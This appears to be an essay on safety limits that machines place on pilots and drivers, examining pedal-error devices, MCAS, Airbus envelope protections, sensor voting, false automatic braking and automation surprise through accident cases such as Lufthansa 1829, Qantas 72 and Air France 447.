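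Drivers can make a similar mistake when parking. A driver means to brake but presses the accelerator, and the car surges forward. The driver is right to try to stop, but believes the pedal is the brake and presses it harder, which makes the car go faster.

Police in Japan record roughly 3,000 pedal-error crashes with injuries a year, about 1 per cent of the country's injury crashes. The figure leaves out the many bumps in car parks that injure nobody. Older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. But old age is only part of the explanation, because a study of North Carolina crash reports for NHTSA found that both the youngest and the oldest drivers had more than their share of these crashes.

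UN Regulation No. 175 sets a common standard for devices that suppress acceleration after a pedal error. It is dated 13 November 2024 and entered into force on 23 June 2025 (United Nations, 2024). An amendment took effect on 11 January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Entry into force*, 2026). It added light goods vehicles and further test scenarios. The regulation sets out how to approve a device, and each country decides whether to require one. Japan will require the devices on new models of automatic passenger car from September 2028, and on imported models a year later.

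The devices detect obstacles in front of and behind the car. In the basic test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester floors the accelerator. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h, and at least 30 per cent slower than it would without the device. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches about 11 km/h in 1.5 metres, so the device would have to keep it below about 7.6 km/h, a speed at which a collision may still dent a bumper. The device helps more if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator, because without the device the same car would be doing 28 km/h after 10 metres.

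A firm limit on acceleration makes sense here because drivers rarely have a good reason to accelerate hard at a wall one metre away. But a driver trapped on a level crossing may need to push through the lowered barrier, which a sensor could detect as an obstacle. Drivers therefore need a way to override the limit. Pressing the accelerator harder is a poor choice of signal, because a driver who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake does the same thing. European speed assistance can use this signal because the drivers it assists usually know which pedal they are pressing. A separate switch, or lifting the foot and pressing again, would be better evidence that the driver means to accelerate.

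### Errors that a limit can catch

Machines can most easily catch errors that show in the vehicle's motion or its distance from an obstacle. A pilot may pull too hard or bank too steeply, and a driver may brake too late. Machines can also detect commands that make a danger worse, such as pulling back on the controls in a stall or pressing the accelerator when facing a wall. They can even act when no command comes, as when a fighter pilot has lost consciousness.

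These errors account for a large share of some kinds of accident. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, cites a review of 75 airline accidents in which the aircraft had left its normal attitude or speed. Stalls accounted for 27 of them, and in 11 of the 75 the pilots made the situation worse by recovering incorrectly. A limit that prevented stalls might have helped in many of the 27, but one that acted only during recovery would have had far fewer chances to help.

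Other errors leave the vehicle flying or driving normally until it is too late. In August 2006, the crew of Comair Flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky, tried to take off from a runway half as long as the one the controller had assigned. Forty-nine of the 50 people on board died. The aircraft accelerated normally, and each command would have been correct on the assigned runway. An automated system would have needed data on which runway the crew were supposed to use to catch the mistake. An airline crew can also stay within the flight envelope while heading for an airport they do not have enough fuel to reach.

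In February 2015, an engine on TransAsia Airways Flight 235 lost power soon after take-off from Taipei, and the captain mistakenly shut down the other one. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 43 people. A computer could have compared the engines and refused to shut down the one that still worked. But an engine that still produces thrust may be on fire, so a hard limit could prevent a crew from shutting it down when they had good reason to. Asking the crew to confirm the shutdown would be safer, if they had time to read the request.

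The evidence therefore supports the premise well for errors the machine can detect from the vehicle's state, but much less well for errors of understanding, unless they lead to a command the machine can detect as dangerous in itself.

### Rescues outside the accident record

Fatal accidents are rare and unrepresentative of flying as a whole. In recent years there have been about 0.14 per million flights, or roughly one in seven million, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*. Crews deal with trouble far more often. In 2013, a US working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers studying flight-deck automation reported that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about one in five normal flights.

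Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated how often pilots contribute to safety, starting from the figure that one-fifth of flights have a malfunction. Airline jets made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016, so about 48.8 million would have had one. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error accounted for 80 per cent of them, or about 310, then pilots managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for every accident attributed to human error.

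The ratio of 157,000 to one overstates how many accidents pilots prevented for each one they caused, because many malfunctions are minor and the aircraft would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. If only one malfunction in 1,000 would have led to an accident without the crew's help, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one they caused. Nobody knows the true share, but it could be small and still leave many more rescues than accidents.

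A presentation from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, lists eight known full stalls in US airline operations in a seven-year period after the Colgan crash. The crews recovered from all eight. This is a small number, and a stick pusher or other protection may have helped in some cases, so the pilots may not deserve all the credit.

Pilots can be good at keeping a flight safe and still know too little about the equipment they use. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Kathy Abbott of the FAA told a conference that crews showed inadequate knowledge of the automation on about 42 per cent of a selected group of flights.

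### Qantas 32

In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments cut wiring, hydraulic lines and fuel lines in the wing, and the aircraft lost some of its automatic flight protections. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the computer's warnings and procedures. They declined to follow a prompt to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance because they doubted the damaged fuel system was sound. They calculated that the aircraft could stop on the available runway, tested how it handled, and landed with all 469 people unharmed.

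Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that no set of procedures can cover every anomaly in a complex aircraft, so crews will sometimes have to improvise. On Qantas 32, for example, the crew had to decide which of the computer's instructions still made sense. They had advantages that many crews lack, with five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three and an aircraft that could stay in the air for well over an hour while they worked.

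The case shows the value of having people on board, but it is weak evidence against safety limits. A rescue counts against a hard limit only if it depended on a command that the limit would have blocked, and nothing suggests that the crew needed to stall the aircraft or exceed its load limit. Much the same is true of US Airways 1549, whose captain chose to land on the river while the computers protected the aircraft from a stall.

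### What accident counts leave out

Investigators study accidents closely, while a crew that prevents one may file a short report or none at all. Aircraft have also become very reliable, which makes human failings more prominent in accident findings, as the Flight Safety Foundation points out. If manufacturers halve the number of mechanical failures and pilots perform exactly as before, the share of accidents attributed to pilots rises.

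The way designers divide the work adds to the effect. Schutte and colleagues describe an approach in which the machine does everything it can and the pilot gets the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest and least connected. The pilot will naturally fail at some of these, but that doesn't mean the machine could have done them better, since they were left to the pilot because the machine couldn't do them.

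Suppose crews face 1,000 serious emergencies, handle 990 well and crash in ten through error. The accident record would contain only the ten, so human error would appear to cause every crash. Replacing the crews with a machine that avoided all ten errors but failed in 20 of the other emergencies would double the number of crashes. A limit on the crews' commands could do much better, because it could prevent some of the ten errors without interfering with most of the 990 rescues.

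### The 94 per cent claim

In 2015, NHTSA published a summary of 5,470 US crashes that investigators had examined between 2005 and 2007. The investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before it, and in 94 per cent of cases this involved the driver. Advocates of automated cars often say this means human error causes 94 per cent of crashes, but NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of the crash and did not assign fault. Investigators may assign the critical reason to a driver who brakes late at a badly designed junction in a car with worn tyres, even though a better junction or new tyres would have prevented the crash.

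About 41 per cent of the drivers' errors in the survey were failures to notice something in time, 33 per cent were poor decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11 per cent were mistakes in handling the car. Another 7 per cent were mostly cases of drivers falling asleep, and the rest did not fit these groups. A system that corrects skids or steering mistakes mainly addresses the handling mistakes. Automatic braking can help with many of the failures to notice, if its sensors detect the obstacle and the car has enough room to stop.

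Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by car insurers, used the same survey to estimate that automated cars would avoid about a third of crashes if they had perfect perception and never became drunk or sleepy, but otherwise drove like people. To avoid most of the others, the cars would also have to choose lower speeds and leave more room than many drivers do. The estimate assumes that the cars would make no new kinds of error.

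A comparison like Webb's for stability control reflects both the crashes that a limit prevents and any that it causes. It is therefore a better guide than the 94 per cent figure, which includes neither.

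## Limits that act on wrong information

The case for blocking dangerous commands also depends on the machine being right when it and the operator disagree. A flight computer blocks a pull on the stick because its data indicate that the wing is close to stalling. If the data are false, the pull may be safe and the computer's correction may endanger the aircraft.

A sensor can give a false reading, a designer can write a rule that does not fit the situation, or a computer can make a processing error. These faults may be rare, but real stalls are also rare, so a very reliable system can be wrong in many of the cases where it conflicts with a pilot's commands, just as an accurate alcohol sensor can stop many sober drivers.

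### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each, false readings from one angle-of-attack sensor caused a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

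The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack their casings produce lift, which tends to raise the nose, so the pilot would need less force on the control column than certification rules require. MCAS corrected this by tilting the whole tailplane to push the nose down. It was built to adjust the aircraft's handling and, unlike Airbus's envelope protections, set no maximum angle of attack, so a pilot who kept pulling could still stall the aircraft.

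MCAS worked as follows:

1. The software took the angle of attack from one of two sensors, alternating between them from flight to flight.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the tailplane by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control column. Pulling the column back, which stops other automatic movements of the 737's tailplane, did not stop MCAS.
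4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS acted again if the reading was still too high.

With a working sensor, the reading would have fallen as the nose went down and MCAS would have stopped, but a faulty sensor could keep showing a high angle of attack, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's first version of MCAS was much weaker. It moved the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees and needed a high load as well as a high angle of attack, so one bad sensor could not trigger it. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds. At those speeds, an aircraft can approach a stall without a high load, and the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing dropped the load condition and raised the maximum movement.

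On Lion Air 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators found that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down movements more than 20 times with the thumb switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The movements added up until neither pilot could hold the nose up.

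The crew could have cut electrical power to the tailplane motor with two switches between the seats. The day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault, another crew did this with help from a third pilot in the cockpit and flew on to Jakarta. That crew did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had little information to guide them.

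The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches that cut power to the tailplane motor and used them, but by then the tailplane was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast. The pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the tailplane when the power is off. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators concentrated on the aircraft. The NTSB replied that they had said too little about the crew, who had left the engines near take-off thrust.

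Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it within seconds. In 2019 the NTSB reported that the company's simulator tests had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On the real flights, the stick shaker rattled and the crews received conflicting speed and altitude readings while MCAS was moving the tailplane.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each real rise in the angle of attack, and it can't move the tailplane further than the pilot can counter by pulling the column.

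MCAS was dangerous because it had great power over a control surface and acted on a reading from one sensor. Boeing preferred to leave the final decision to the pilot, but it still built a function that could overpower one. The accidents do not show that hard limits are worse than soft ones, since MCAS was neither.

### Lufthansa 1829

The Airbus A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, but on Lufthansa Flight 1829 two of them gave wrong readings at the same time. The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich in rain on 5 November 2014. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees during the climb, and a minute later the second stuck at 4.6 degrees. The flight computers compared the three readings, found two that nearly agreed, and rejected the third, which was correct.

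At first, both frozen readings were below the threshold for stall protection. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft nears the speed of sound, so the computers lower that threshold as the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) rises. Several minutes into the climb, the threshold fell below the frozen readings, and the computers treated an aircraft in normal flight as if it were close to stalling.

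The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, describes a flight in which the co-pilot noticed odd markings on the speed scale near 31,000 feet and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend, and the crew could not stop the descent with ordinary movements of the stick. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before they stopped it about a minute later.

The protection could also keep itself active, because a descending aircraft speeds up, which raises the Mach number and lowers the threshold further. EASA warned in an emergency directive, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, that in the worst case the nose-down command "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs".

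Airbus had provided no switch to turn off the protection. After regaining control, the pilots had to keep pulling on the stick to hold the nose up while exchanging messages with maintenance staff on the ground. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the staff first suggested switching off the third air data unit, which received the correct reading, but this had no effect. Twelve minutes later, the staff identified the two frozen sensors. When the crew switched off the second unit, the flight computers changed to Alternate Law, a mode without the full protections, and the pilots no longer had to pull on the stick.

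Cutting off the computers' data had worked as an improvised way to release the limit. The directive led to a procedure in which crews switch off two of the three units, and regulators later ordered airlines to replace some types of sensor.

Frozen sensors can also stop a protection from acting when it should. In November 2008 the crew of an XL Airways A320 slowed the aircraft near Perpignan, France, to test its low-speed protection. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that water had entered two of the angle-of-attack sensors when staff rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and it froze in flight. The protection did not activate, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

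### Warsaw, 1993

When Lufthansa Flight 2904, an A320, landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in September 1993, its sensors worked, but the landing did not fit the designers' definition of one. The crew expected a crosswind, so they flew faster than normal and banked to the right, but the wind had shifted behind them. The right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheels about nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

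Aircraft slow down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. The A320's computers kept the reversers locked until the landing gear on both sides carried enough weight. They raised the spoilers only when both sides carried that weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. Only the right gear was on the runway, and its wheels were sliding on a film of water, so the computers blocked both devices for nine seconds. The wheel brakes began to work a few seconds after that.

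Those seconds left the aircraft less room to stop. The runway was 2,800 metres long, and the aircraft was moving at about 80 metres per second. From the first touch it had 2,030 metres left, so it could have stopped with an average deceleration of roughly 80²/(2 × 2,030), or about 1.6 m/s². After the second touch it had 1,275 metres left and needed about 2.5 m/s², which is hard to achieve on a wet runway. It went off the end and hit an earth bank, and two people died.

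The calculation overstates the delay caused by the rule, because no aircraft brakes fully on one set of wheels. The Polish investigators mostly blamed the crew's decisions and the outdated wind information, and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor.

The rule was meant to stop reversers from opening in flight, which can destroy an aircraft. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. The designers wanted strong evidence of a landing before allowing reverse thrust, but they chose evidence that a crew following normal crosswind technique on a very wet runway might not produce.

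Airbus later lowered the weight needed to raise the spoilers and has kept adjusting this logic. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists software that makes the spoilers available in more landings and reduces hard landings after a bounce. These aims conflict because raising the spoilers too late lengthens the landing, but raising them during a bounce drops the aircraft back onto the runway.

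### Qantas 72

The upset of Qantas Flight 72 began with bad data that the voting should have removed. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending spikes, brief false values, for every quantity it measured. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

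The other two units were sending correct data, but the flight computers had a flaw in how they handled spikes. When one reading jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to the live readings. This worked for a single spike. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it in their calculation and responded as if the angle of attack were high enough for a stall.

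Investigators said this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, as quoted in Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*. The investigators never established what caused the spikes. Airbus redesigned the calculation.

Testing is unlikely to find a fault like this by chance, because it appears only when an air data unit fails in an unusual way and two spikes occur a particular interval apart. The long safe record before the accident was evidence that the fault was rare, but the crew could not use it to judge whether the computers were right on that day.

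### The A320 software action of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive that reproduces the official findings. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, reports that the pitch-down probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer took over from another.

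These computers, called ELACs, carry out the pilot's commands and enforce many of the A320's limits. Some had recently received software called L104, which Airbus had written to keep envelope protection available after more kinds of failure. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, identified a weakness "in case of exposure to solar flares". It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the structure. The main remedy was to return to the previous version of the software, which the alert told airlines to do before the next flight.

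About 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family in service, needed the change. The work took about three hours per aircraft, and many needed only a software upload. Fewer than 100 were still grounded by 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC.

The suspected cause is a single event upset, in which a fast particle passes through a chip and flips a stored bit between 0 and 1. Airbus blamed solar radiation, but SIDC points out that no burst of solar protons was under way that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The evidence for either is indirect, since a flipped bit leaves no damage for investigators to find. Airbus reached its conclusion by using a simulator to rule out other explanations.

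Particles alter bits in aircraft computers fairly often, so engineers design the computers to tolerate it. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes two common protections. Three channels can perform the same calculation, so that two correct results outvote a corrupted one. The software can also keep three copies of important data and repair any copy that changes. Dewi Daniels, a safety engineer who worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, suspects that L104 contained new functions without enough of either protection, though he says this is a guess.

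In July 2026, EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) kept the ban on L104 and allowed airlines to install other approved versions as well as the earlier one. It still described the computer malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB had not published a final report by early October 2026. Neither agency has attributed the movement to one of the new protections. The case nevertheless shows that adding protective software can create new ways for a computer to fail, even when the software is meant to make the protections more dependable.

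### Unneeded braking in cars

Drivers face the same problem when automatic emergency braking responds to an obstacle that is not there. Radar may mistake a metal plate in the road or an overhead sign for an obstacle, and a camera may misread a shadow. Software faults can also be responsible. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update had interrupted communication between two chips, which could cause false collision warnings or sudden braking.

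In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That month it also opened an investigation into Honda's system, which it extended to about three million vehicles in 2024. Complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Tesla owners had complained, but many people who experience brief false braking never report it. Drivers can also mistake a justified intervention for a false one if they did not see the hazard.

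NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes two tests for false interventions. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must add less than 0.25 g of braking in both. These are sensible minimum tests, but passing them gives little assurance that the system won't brake falsely at bridges, on bends or in low sun.

The main danger of unneeded braking is a collision from behind. If a car loses speed and the following driver brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by the lost speed multiplied by the delay. One second of braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by 8 m/s, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds the gap shrinks by 12 metres. If the system instead brakes from 30 m/s to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 metres, which is more than many drivers leave on a motorway. A false intervention therefore does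 much less harm if the system stops braking as soon as the supposed obstacle disappears.

### Voting and shared causes

Engineers' usual defence against a bad sensor is to fit three and use the middle value or the two that agree. If each sensor fails independently on a share *p* of flights, the chance that at least two fail on the same flight is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

which is close to 3*p*² when *p* is small. With *p* at one in 10,000, two or more sensors fail together on only about one flight in 33 million.

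If ice or another shared cause disabled most of the sensors at once on one flight in a million, that would account for most of the wrong majority answers, even though it is 100 times rarer than the failure of any one sensor. The table assumes that the majority gives a wrong answer whenever most of the sensors have failed.

| Sensors | Independent failures only | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
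| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 970,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Over 30 million flights, a majority of three sensors would be wrong about once if the sensors failed only independently, and about 31 times if ice could also disable them together. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would barely help, because the ice would disable them too.

The independent column is also too pessimistic, so the real contrast is greater. Two sensors that break for unrelated reasons will usually show different values, so the computer can detect a fault. But if two sensors freeze within a minute of each other in the same air, as on Lufthansa 1829, they may show nearly the same value, and the computer will treat the matching values as correct.

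Airbus' *Safety first #26* (2018) warns that ridges of ice under an aircraft's nose can disturb the air reaching the speed sensors, so that the measured speed is too low even though the sensors work. Maintenance staff can also cause a shared error by making the same mistake on several sensors, as with the rinsing at Perpignan. Identical software in every channel will repeat the same design error, and comparing the channels will not reveal it. Airbus therefore gave the A320 two types of flight control computer, with different processors and separately written programs.

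### Independent measurements, capped authority and withdrawal

A better check on a group of similar sensors is a measurement that works in a different way. Airbus has developed a substitute for measured airspeed that uses the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor, as Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes. The wing's lift, which is *nW* for a load factor *n* and a weight *W*, also depends on speed *V*, air density *ρ*, wing area *S* and a coefficient *C*<sub>L</sub> that the angle of attack largely determines, so

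*V* = √[2*nW*/(*ρSC*<sub>L</sub>)].

Small errors have little effect on the calculated speed. If the crew enter a weight 4 per cent too high, for example, the calculated speed is only about 2 per cent too high. Comparing it with the measured speed can reveal when the speed sensors agree on a false value. But the calculation needs a correct angle of attack, so it would not have helped to find the true speed on Lufthansa 1829, where the angle-of-attack vanes were frozen.

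The same equation can also predict the angle of attack from a trusted speed. Simpler checks may help too. A free vane moves with every small change in the airflow, but the first two sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had shown constant values for several minutes before the protection activated. A computer could have treated those constant values as a sign of failure, although it would need to allow for very smooth air.

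Designers can also limit the damage from a mistaken intervention by capping how far, how hard or how often the machine may act. The first version of MCAS, which was limited to 0.6 degrees of movement, would have been much easier to counter than the version that flew. A cap is most useful when the operator can overcome the largest possible error with normal effort. But a cap that makes a stick pusher or an emergency brake too weak to cause an accident may also make it too weak to prevent one.

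When sensors disagree and the computer cannot determine which is right, it can withdraw the limit. With two sensors, this is the only safe course because there is no majority, and the redesigned MCAS does this. Withdrawal restores the pilot's full control but removes the protection, often when the crew are already dealing with false warnings and must adapt to an aircraft that handles differently. It does not help when the sensors agree on a wrong value.

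The computer can fall back on a weaker limit that relies on other data, instead of removing every limit. After some failures, Airbus's L104 software still stopped the pilot from raising the nose too far, using the aircraft's pitch, which does not come from the angle-of-attack vanes. Pitch is a poorer guide to a stall than angle of attack, because an aircraft can stall with its nose low, but the limit would delay a stall caused by pulling up too steeply. Airlines lost this fallback when they removed L104 from their aircraft in November 2025.

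## Automation surprise

When a flight computer withdraws a limit, the aircraft responds differently to the controls, and the pilot may not realise why. This is one form of automation surprise, a mismatch between what the operator expects the automation to do and what it does. The term also covers systems that set no limits, such as cruise control and autopilots, and most of the research concerns autopilots.

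Unlike startle, an automation surprise can happen in complete silence. It can also happen when the automation is working as designed. One airline pilot told Dutch researchers that if a crew enter a new approach while already flying one, the aircraft may head back to the point where the approach begins. The pilot knew why this happened but reported that for "a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

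Automation is more likely to surprise people who do not understand it. Researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by the automation. Depending on the case, between 19 and 86 per cent gave a complete and correct answer. Pilots with more flying experience did no better, and a pilot can misunderstand the automation for years before a flight reveals the mistake.

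In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed incident reports filed by US pilots. They count as surprises cases in which the automation raises an alert, moves the controls unexpectedly or disconnects.

### From a mode change to a wrong correction

Many surprises involve a change in the automation's mode, the setting that determines how it interprets a command. In January 1992, an Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew might have entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is only about 850 feet per minute. Researchers call this kind of mistake mode confusion.

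An automation surprise becomes dangerous when the machine changes mode or acts with little indication to the crew, and they misinterpret what they see. They then correct for the problem they think they have, which makes the real one worse.

In April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was landing at Nagoya when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The captain noticed, but the crew failed to cancel the mode. With the autopilot engaged, the first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. On most aircraft, pushing that hard would have disconnected the autopilot, but here it stayed on and tilted the tailplane the other way to climb. No alarm warned the pilots that the tailplane was working against them. When they gave up the landing and applied full power, the nose rose to more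 than 50 degrees and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

### Surveys and simulator studies

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did much of the early research on automation surprise, and in 1997 they wrote a widely cited review of it with Charles Billings, a former NASA scientist. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports a survey of airline pilots and a simulator experiment, both on the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. The 20 pilots in the experiment mostly coped with routine tasks and had difficulty mainly in unusual situations with little time, such as an aborted take-off.

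These studies covered early computerised cockpits. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* extended the work by surveying 167 pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation follows a different design philosophy. These pilots also reported surprises, including actions by the automation that they had not expected. Woods and Sarter concluded in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews and automation were failing to coordinate, and that such problems were more than a series of small, unrelated glitches.

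A questionnaire completed by 200 Dutch airline pilots is the best source on how often surprises occur on ordinary flights, which interviews and simulators cannot show. De Boer and Hurts first reported it in *Automation surprise*. The pilots, who had a median of 7,500 flying hours, described the last time they had wondered what the automation was doing. They experienced about three surprises a year each, or roughly one every 110 flights at their median of 28 flights a month. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news summary, reports a similar figure of two mode confusions a year from a less well documented survey of 145 pilots.

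In 90 per cent of the surprises reported in the Dutch questionnaire, the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one case involved damage. This suggests that crews usually sort out the confusion before it matters, although the questionnaire could not include pilots who had died in accidents.

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same answers to compare two explanations. One is complacency, meaning that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The other is that pilots keep to their existing frame, in Landman's sense, until the mismatch becomes too large. They favour the second. In 89 per cent of cases the pilot noticed the problem without help from an alarm or a colleague, and 59 per cent of pilots did not trust the automation any less afterwards.

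The survey's answers about causes are weaker evidence than they look. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of events. De Boer and Dekker take this as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems are very reliable, but some of the systems may really have malfunctioned. They also report that only 12 per cent blamed excessive trust or complacency, but this is 38 mentions out of 315 reasons given. As a share of the 180 events, which must be how the malfunction figure was calculated, it is 21 per cent. Complacent pilots may also fail to notice a surprise, or prefer not to call themselves complacent. The survey is a good guide to how often pilots notice surprises, but it does not rule out over-trust as a common cause.

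### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the BEA's final report, it was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic while the captain rested and two co-pilots flew. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which sense air pressure to measure speed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too.

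The flight computers also changed the control law, the set of rules that turns movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces. An A330 normally flies in normal law, which includes all its envelope protections. The computers use the middle of three measured speeds and reject one that differs too much from the others. If the remaining two disagree, or if the chosen value falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. On this flight they kept the load limit but dropped the limit on the angle of attack, so the pilots could stall the aircraft.

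The stick still commanded a load factor in pitch, much as before, but in roll it now moved the control surfaces directly. The pilot flying rocked the stick from side to side to control the roll. He also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. The tailplane moved automatically from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there, which made recovery harder. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the airspeed readings failed, killing all 228 people on board.

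The false speeds had lasted only about a minute. When all three displays agreed again, the aircraft was still near the top of its climb, but the stall protection did not return. The other co-pilot had read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it meant and might still have held the common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

The computers may not have needed to drop the protection. The vanes that measured the angle of attack still gave useful readings, but the angle at which the computers had to intervene depended on the Mach number, which the computers could no longer trust. Using the strictest threshold at every speed might have pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, because in cruise the aircraft normally flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and turbulence can briefly cross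 that gap. A looser limit, set well above such brief peaks, might still have kept the angle from reaching the 40 degrees it reached on this flight. Its designers would have had to show that failed vanes could not trigger it wrongly, as later happened on Lufthansa 1829.

### A warning that stopped when the pilot pulled

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped as the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

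The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because a vane needs enough airflow to point the right way. This prevents false warnings, for example on the ground. But in the stall, the measured speeds were very low even though the aircraft was moving fast. Just before impact, it was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at about 108, or roughly 150 knots along its path if there was no wind.

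Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it reduced the angle of attack and raised the measured speed, so the readings became valid and the warning came back. Pulling the stick back, the wrong action, lowered the measured speed again and silenced the warning. The BEA found that the pilot flying had pulled back at least twice in response to the returning warning.

This helps explain why the captain could not understand what he found, but not why the co-pilots had ignored the warning for its first 54 seconds. They may have taken two short warnings at the start for false alarms. An alert about the change of altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous warning, so the crew may not have registered the new sound. The pilot flying may have thought the shaking of the stall came from flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot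 where to steer, had also reappeared and was indicating a climb.

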